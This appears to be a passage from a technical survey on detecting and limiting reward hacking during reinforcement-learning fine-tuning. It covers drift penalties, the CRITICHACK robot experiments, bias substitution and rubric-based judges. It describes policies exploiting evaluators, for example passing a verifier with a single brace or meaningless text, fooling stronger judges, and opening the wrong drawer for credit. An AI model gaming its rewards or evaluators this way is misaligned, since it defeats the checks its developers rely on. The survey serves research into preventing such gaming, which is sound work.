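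The worst-case value was more useful for choosing among runs. The paper reports Max-Min results for nine values of $\rho$ in each of four environments, and only 13 of the 36 settings beat the reference policy. In every environment, the setting with the best worst-case value was one of those 13. Picking a setting at random in each environment would produce this result about 1.4% of the time. This is some evidence that a quantity based on drift can identify good policies without access to the true reward.

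In all four environments, the same rule chose an ORPO policy no better than the reference, even though other ORPO settings had beaten the reference in three of them. The values for different $\rho$ are not strictly comparable, since assuming a higher correlation rules out more of the harmful reward functions.

### Distances between words

KL penalizes replacing "cat" with "kitten" as much as replacing it with "table" if the reference model gives "kitten" and "table" the same probability. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the change to "table" more. Its penalty uses the Wasserstein distance between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each position in a response. Probability moved from one token to another is weighted by the distance between their embeddings in the frozen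 reference model. If a policy moves 80% of its probability from "cat" to a token 0.3 away, the Wasserstein distance is 0.24. If the token is 2 away, the Wasserstein distance is 1.6.

Computing this distance exactly for a whole vocabulary would be too slow. Na and colleagues add an entropy term, which lets a simple algorithm approximate the distance by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. They also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each model and the 512 nearest neighbours of each token. Each training step then takes only 2.5% longer than with KL.

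They trained Gemma 2B on summarization and dialogue, and GPT-4 compared the responses. The table gives percentage win rates.

| Penalty | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

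Each figure comes from 250 comparisons, so the direct win rates against KL have a standard error of about 3 points. The Wasserstein penalty's lead over KL is convincing for this model, but with Gemma 7B its win rate on summaries was only 53.2%.

Total variation did very poorly on summaries, which Na and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They report that the penalties based on probability ratios trained stably only within narrow ranges of the coefficient, while their own penalty worked over a wider range. Some of their penalty's advantage may therefore come from being easier to optimize.

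The new Wasserstein penalty behaved much like a milder KL penalty. When Na and colleagues put both on a common scale, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training, and the Wasserstein penalty rose 0.58 units for each unit of KL. They did not track the reward model's errors, so the experiment cannot show which penalty better indicates when those errors grow.

As with ORPO, a more accurate calculation did not help. Running 30 rounds of rescaling instead of 10 lowered the win rate against KL from 60.8% to 53.6%. Stopping after 5 rounds lowered it to 32.8%.

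The penalty also raised the share of 5,000 code generation problems solved on the first attempt from 8.3% to 8.8%. The reward in this experiment came from compiling and running the programs instead of from a learned reward model. The gain is small, but if it is real, protection against such a model's mistakes cannot explain it.

Token embeddings, like embeddings of whole responses, may not predict reward error well. For example, "rose" and "fell" may have similar embeddings, but swapping them can make a summary false.

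### Distances in the reward model's features

The IBL penalty uses InfoRM's compressed features instead. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of each response's Mahalanobis distance to the reference responses. Miao and colleagues, who proposed IBL, trained policies against InfoRM with IBL, with a KL penalty and with no penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the results. The table shows IBL's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

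| Base model | Helpfulness prompts, against no penalty | Helpfulness prompts, against KL | Harmlessness prompts, against no penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 6.0 |

On the harmlessness prompts, policies trained against InfoRM without a penalty still showed some reward hacking. IBL clearly helped, but it was only slightly better than KL. On the helpfulness prompts, where Miao and colleagues found no explicit hacking even without a penalty, IBL beat KL by a wide margin. Most of IBL's advantage over KL therefore came from permitting useful changes, not from preventing more hacking. Miao and colleagues similarly argue that KL restricts the policy's exploration too much.

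IBL seemed to help more when there was more hacking to prevent. In a separate experiment with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which lowers the risk of hacking, IBL's lead on harmlessness over training without a penalty was only 8.7 points.

Miao and colleagues also cite the low share of outliers (MOP) under IBL as evidence that IBL reduces reward hacking. But IBL penalizes the same distance that MOP uses, so MOP would fall even if the policy had found an exploit that InfoRM's features don't capture. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because they don't use those features.

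### Judging a penalty by unrelated measures

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this circularity in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, which studies image generators. When they compare methods, they ignore any measure computed with an image encoder used in a training penalty, or with a closely related one.

Passaro and colleagues start with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a standard penalty that approximates KL. That penalty compares the steps by which two models turn noise into an image, so it can grow even when the finished images have the same distribution. They keep it for stability and add a second penalty on the finished images.

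One option is the Fréchet distance between image features. If $m$ and $S$ are the features' mean and covariance, it is

$$\|m_\pi-m_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(S_\pi+S_{\mathrm{ref}}-2\big(S_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}S_\pi S_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For the earlier policy that raised one feature's standard deviation from 1 to 3, it is 4.

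Another option is MMD, computed from the generator's own compressed image codes without a separate encoder. An image's reward increases with its distance from the current model's other images for the same prompt and decreases with its distance from the reference model's images. A third option rewards only diversity, measured with DreamSim, a perceptual similarity model.

The tasks were to draw specified combinations of objects and render specified text, and automatic checks supplied the rewards. A penalty can reduce drift just by slowing training, so Passaro and colleagues compared runs at the first checkpoint where each reached a given reward. The table gives averages over three runs, all at a reward of 0.96. Drift is a Fréchet distance computed with a separate image encoder.

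| Penalty | Objects, drift | Objects, diversity | Text, drift | Text, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty alone, best setting | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With diversity reward | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Strengthening the standard penalty could not match these results on the object task, because the model then failed to reach 0.96 in every run. The extra penalties added only 3% to 9% to the time per step. The MMD result is the cleanest because it used no image encoder. The Fréchet penalty used the same distance formula as the drift measure, so the two remain somewhat similar even with different encoders.

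The experiment uses drift and lost diversity as its signs of reward hacking, so it can't test whether drift predicts a loss of quality. Two models of human image preferences gave the new policies and the standard method comparable scores. Because these models rate one image at a time, they would not detect a generator that makes nearly the same image every time, but their scores provide no evidence that reducing drift improved individual images.

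### Penalizing only suspicious responses

Another approach keeps KL but changes which responses it applies to. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) penalizes only images whose proxy rewards look suspiciously high. It measures each image's uncertainty as its rank under the proxy minus its average rank under two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch under the proxy but only 40% and 50% under the other two, its uncertainty is $0.95-0.45=0.50$. When the other models rank an image about as high as the proxy does, its uncertainty is near zero, and the policy can move away from the reference on that image without a penalty.

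He and colleagues report that penalizing about 10% of each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking. If so, most of the change an ordinary KL penalty discourages was harmless, and deciding which responses to penalize may matter more than the choice of distance.

Unlike distance in the proxy's own features, disagreement between the proxy and the auxiliary models can expose errors that the proxy cannot represent, provided that the auxiliary models detect them. One auxiliary model rates aesthetic quality and the other predicts human preferences, so they can give a low score to an image with perfectly legible text and an ugly background, even if the proxy scores only the text. However, disagreement can also flag an excellent rendering of the text merely because the image is plain.

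Besides its selective penalty, GARDO periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, much like the moving anchor of Ackermann and colleagues, and strengthens the training signal from good images that differ from the rest. In a small simulation with several separate clusters of high reward, the policy found the clusters with this diversity bonus alone. An improvement from the full method is therefore not evidence that the selective penalty helps on its own.

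### The reward model stays wrong

No penalty corrects the reward model. In the summary example, the reference policy writes one or two sentences, and three would be best. Suppose the policy can write up to six, and an IBL-style penalty subtracts $\gamma$ times the Mahalanobis distance, which is $|n-1.5|/0.5$ for $n$ sentences. Each sentence after the second adds 3 points to the score and $2\gamma$ to the penalty. The policy therefore writes six sentences if $\gamma$ is below 1.5 and two if it is above 1.5, and no value of $\gamma$ makes three the unique best choice.

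Squaring the distance changes the result. With $\gamma=0.25$, the policy writes three sentences, which is ideal. With $\gamma=0.1$, it writes five, and the true reward is 5, below the reference policy's average of 6.5. The distance measure is the same throughout, so whether the penalty succeeds depends on its shape and coefficient. The reward model still gives six sentences the highest score, and a policy under a weaker penalty would exploit the same mistake.

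A distance can also become less informative once a policy trains against it, because the policy then gains by raising its score in ways the distance doesn't detect. The policy could invent sources if the distance uses fixed features, as in the earlier example, or move to regions where the discriminator is inaccurate if the distance is learned. ORPO's discriminator detected no unvisited state-action pairs in pandemic or glucose control, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* warns that it may have missed rare ones.

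The altered images in Marchant and colleagues' experiments evaded the critic in a similar way. An engineer who wants to use a distance as a warning signal should therefore keep it out of the training penalty, and preferably compute it from features the penalty doesn't use.

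## Experiments on fresh outputs: testing the evaluator where the policy has gone

Engineers can measure a reward model's errors directly by sampling what the policy now produces, obtaining better judgments of a few hundred outputs, and comparing those judgments with the reward model's scores. Ono and colleagues did this with a gold model and found that the reward model's accuracy fell toward 50% during ordinary training. The test requires labels, but it can reveal errors that the reward model's features don't represent. Engineers can sometimes run it on the initial policy's outputs to learn, before training, which errors the policy will exploit.

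### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm didn't do this and instead pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure meant stacking a decoy cube instead. The simulator tracked every object, so the researchers knew the true outcome of each attempt.

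The main reward model, Robometer, estimated each attempt's probability of success from eight frames. On the usual test, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. In most failures the robot achieved little, and Robometer easily gave those low scores. Successes outscored wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, but just 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

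Training against the reward model Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 25%. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 14 points and wrong-object failures by only 2, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect as Robometer. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8% of attempts before training, 24% after training against Robometer, and 10% after training on the simulator's measure.

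Success kept rising in these runs, so an engineer who watched only the average true reward would have seen nothing wrong.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p_\beta(c)$ be the resulting share of attempts with outcome $c$. When the penalty is strong, so that $1/\beta$ is near zero,

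$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32. The reward model didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. Both beat the many attempts that achieved little, so both became more common.

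The comparison changes when one outcome can replace only certain others. In the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that decoy stacks would increase only in the one arrangement, out of three, that had a nearly red decoy in the second position. Decoy stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

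To use the rule as a check, an engineer runs the initial policy, labels each outcome, scores every attempt, and compares the average scores. The rule predicted the right direction in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. They note that Shapira and colleagues derived the same condition for sycophancy in language models and confirmed the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling.

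The rule predicts the size of a change less well. For one reward, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial attempts to match the gain in score that training achieved. This predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also create new behaviour. To use the rule, someone also has to name the suspected failure in advance, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to score.

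### Similar distances, different outcomes

Luo and colleagues also measured how far each drawer policy moved from its starting point. The table gives KL in nats per decision and changes in percentage points. The verifier is a small classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, and the warm start is a policy already trained on learned rewards.

| Starting policy and reward | KL | Success | Wrong-object failures |
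|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start, Robometer | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Supervised start, simulator's measure | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Warm start, Robometer times verifier | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Warm start, verifier alone | 2.45 | +15.9 | −1.1 |

The policies that moved furthest from the warm start had the fewest wrong-object failures. Distance therefore didn't explain the difference between rewards, and no single KL threshold would separate the good policies from the bad ones.

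Within the warm-start Robometer runs, however, wrong-object failures rose along with KL, by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at the four checkpoints. KL measured how much a policy had changed, but not whether the change was bad. The comparison covers only KL from the initial policy, so a distance measured in Robometer's features might have done better.

### Removing the unwanted credit

Training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score them. A robot that had opened the upper drawer got no credit for it, because that drawer now appeared untouched.

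This lowered the average score of wrong-object drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. As the rule predicted, training then increased these failures no more than training on the simulator's own measure did. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help.

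The repair needs a simulator but no labels. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. A similar repair for text might strip the references from an answer before scoring it, but then the policy would get no credit for real sources either.

### Reward errors that help or do no harm

Comparing a response's score with the policy's average also helps explain why a reward model's overall accuracy says little about training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simple policy with one feature per response. Under policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, the logit of a response (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability) changes at the rate

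$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big).$$

A response that scores below average loses probability, so the size of the error in its low score usually doesn't matter. Among responses that score above average, common ones gain probability faster than rare ones, so training can settle on a mediocre answer.

In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is initially zero, so the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's, and training stalls at the mediocre response. Suppose a flawed reward model gives the mediocre response −1 instead. Its logit falls while the best response's rises, and the policy reaches the best response sooner than it would with the true reward.

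Errors on very rare responses are also harmless, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely change the policy if the responses' initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With features of length 1 and errors of at most 1 point, the limit for keeping the change in the policy to 1% is about one in a million at time 1 and one in 24 billion at time 2, where the unit of time is arbitrary. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier example in which the optimal policy greatly increased the probability of an initially very rare response.

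Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if the rejected response $y^-$ scores below the preferred one $y^+$. The new measure also forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average $\bar V$ for that prompt:

$$r(y^-)<\max\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\}.$$

If the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5 and the policy's average is 0.8, the ranking is wrong but the rejected response is unlikely to gain probability.

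They trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the achievable gain. But every rank correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

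Shang and colleagues got much worse results when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. The correlations turned negative, and picking the most accurate reward model gave up a large part of the best possible gain. They attribute this to the change of prompts, although the benchmark's responses also come from different sources. Even the test on the training prompts isn't a full test on fresh outputs, because the ranked pairs come from an existing dataset and only $\bar V$ comes from the policy's own samples.

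### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Engineers often remove a known bias from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the policy may then exploit a related bias instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response.

| Result | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
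|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so an engineer who checked only that and answer length would have judged the correction a success. Training without a length penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the decline in trivia accuracy. It is less clear that overconfidence was the reason, since stated confidence rose only slightly and shorter answers may have left out useful reasoning.

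Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and $\beta=1$. Under the exact KL-penalized solution, each feature's average shifts by its covariance with the score. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, both averages rise by 0.5. If engineers then remove length from the score, average length falls to 0.5 below its reference value, and average confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5. If the two features were uncorrelated, removing length would not change the shift in confidence.

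A test on a fixed dataset from another source can't distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing four settings with the same test data, the same reward models before and after correction, and the same true reward. The correction succeeds in the first setting, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another without any benefit in the third, and lowers the true reward without changing the bias in the fourth. Every score computed from the fixed data is identical in all four settings, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the data.

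They also prove that outputs from policies optimized against the old and the corrected reward are enough to distinguish the four cases, if someone measures the true reward and every other suspected bias on those outputs. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. The test can't reveal a shift to an unmeasured bias. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported all the evidence needed to show success.

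One published correction for length reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models when Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-N sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt. Among those responses, the correction left four of the five models favouring shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

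### When the evaluator is a language model with a rubric

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a language model as the evaluator. It receives a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good answer) and marks which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected.

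With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's results. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

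The share of new credits that are wrong could have risen without the judge becoming less accurate. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 2% of all criteria in every 25-step window, while real improvements drop from 3% of criteria to 1% as the policy runs out of easy gains. The share of new credits that are wrong then rises from 40% to 67%. The widening gap between the two judges' total rewards is better evidence of a growing problem.

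A stronger judge can't find faults that the rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original. But judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

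The policy may also learn to fool the stronger judge. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also fooled the gold judge, winning 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each checkpoint with both a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and checks whether the two score curves diverge. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect this signal. But if the policy learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, their scores can rise together.

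Failures can also appear suddenly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. The training reward from one model trained to verify mathematics answers agreed with GPT-4o's judgments for about 450 iterations, then diverged sharply. The policy had learned to pass the verifier by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. Testing the verifier on the policy's outputs at iteration 400 would have revealed little wrong.

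Some researchers therefore update the evaluator throughout training. In Li, Chen and colleagues' *EvoRS* (2026), an AI agent examines fresh responses and their scores every five steps. It proposes changes to the reward, tests them on the same recent responses, and keeps a change only if it helps. On writing tasks, 6.5% of final outputs showed signs of reward hacking in an independent check, compared with 7.7% before training and 10.1% to 14.7% for four other methods. On role-play tasks, using the final version of the reward from the start led to a score of 60.6, compared with 65.7 for the evolving reward and 60.9 for the untrained model. An evaluator that suits the policy at the end of training may therefore not suit it at the beginning.

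### Warning signs that need no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that requires no labels or outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions, and calculated how much less likely those responses became without the rubric. The average difference per token estimates a KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the same policy without it. A small difference means the policy already answers as if it had seen the rubric.

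In each of four runs, this gap narrowed as the panel's reward rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. This is unusually good evidence for a label-free signal, although 100 steps is a wide margin in the medical run that peaked at step 200. The signal compares two versions of the current policy rather than measuring drift since the start of training, and it can't reveal faults in the rubric.

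An auditing program can also search the policy's training outputs for suspicious patterns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces such a detector and a test environment that plants known biases in a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in similar experiments, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent given no information about the judge flagged all six runs.

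Evidence on simpler behavioural signals, such as answer length or the number of tool calls, comes mostly from individual cases. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and evaluation scores fall, Verma advises checking each component of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. This is one practitioner's experience with small training runs, and the advice applies once accuracy has dropped. The case doesn't show that behaviour changes before the reward does.

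The robot experiments are a more controlled example. Wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint, but so were the success rate and the reward model's score. Counting these failures revealed a problem that the success rate did not show, but the count did not rise before the other two measures.

### What fresh labels cost

The tests differ greatly in how many outputs they need and who judges them.

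| Test | Fresh outputs | Source of judgment | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 120 to 512 attempts | Simulator or a person | Once, before training |
| Shang and colleagues | 10 responses to each of 500 prompts | Existing pairs, relabelled by a gold model | Once, before training |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, panel | Responses to 300 prompts | Three stronger models | Every 25 steps |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, rubric gap | 10 responses to each of 300 prompts | None | Throughout training |
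| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | Responses to 1,000 prompts | GPT-4o | Every checkpoint |

Testing before training takes by far the least work. Luo and colleagues' check takes at most 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label the videos by hand, while a single training run uses 5,040. The panel of judges takes more work because each of the three models assesses every criterion separately. If each of 300 prompts had ten criteria, one checkpoint would require 9,000 judgments.

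Results from small samples can be misleading. Verma describes an evaluation in which the ranking of models changed when the sample grew from 36 examples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of pairs ranked wrongly, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 1,400 labelled pairs from each of the two checkpoints.

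Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one response in 1,000 is seriously bad, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires labeling about 3,000 responses. A stronger model can label them cheaply, but then the test depends on that model recognizing the failure.

### Using a distance to choose what to label

A distance that is too unreliable to use for stopping a training run can still help engineers choose which responses to label. Suppose one response in 1,000 is seriously bad, and a Mahalanobis distance flags 2% of responses, including 80% of the bad ones. About 4% of flagged responses are then bad. Labelling 100 of them gives a 98% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 10% for 100 responses chosen at random.

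Engineers would still need labels for some of the unflagged responses. If they label 400 and find no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, roughly 35 times the true rate of about 0.02% among unflagged responses in this example. The method also fails when the failure doesn't affect the distance, as in the earlier example of invented sources, because flagged responses are then no more likely to be bad than the rest. Labeling a random sample, or using a distance computed from another model's features, protects against this.

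Engineers can also use density ratios to tell when old labels are out of date. If they reweight $n$ labels from an earlier checkpoint, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old comparisons, the labels are about as useful as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ fresh ones, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two checkpoints. At a divergence of 9, 500 old labels count as about 50. Engineers can estimate the divergence from sampled responses because they have both checkpoints and can compute each response's probability. The sample can miss rare responses, so some fresh labels are worth collecting even when the estimate is low.
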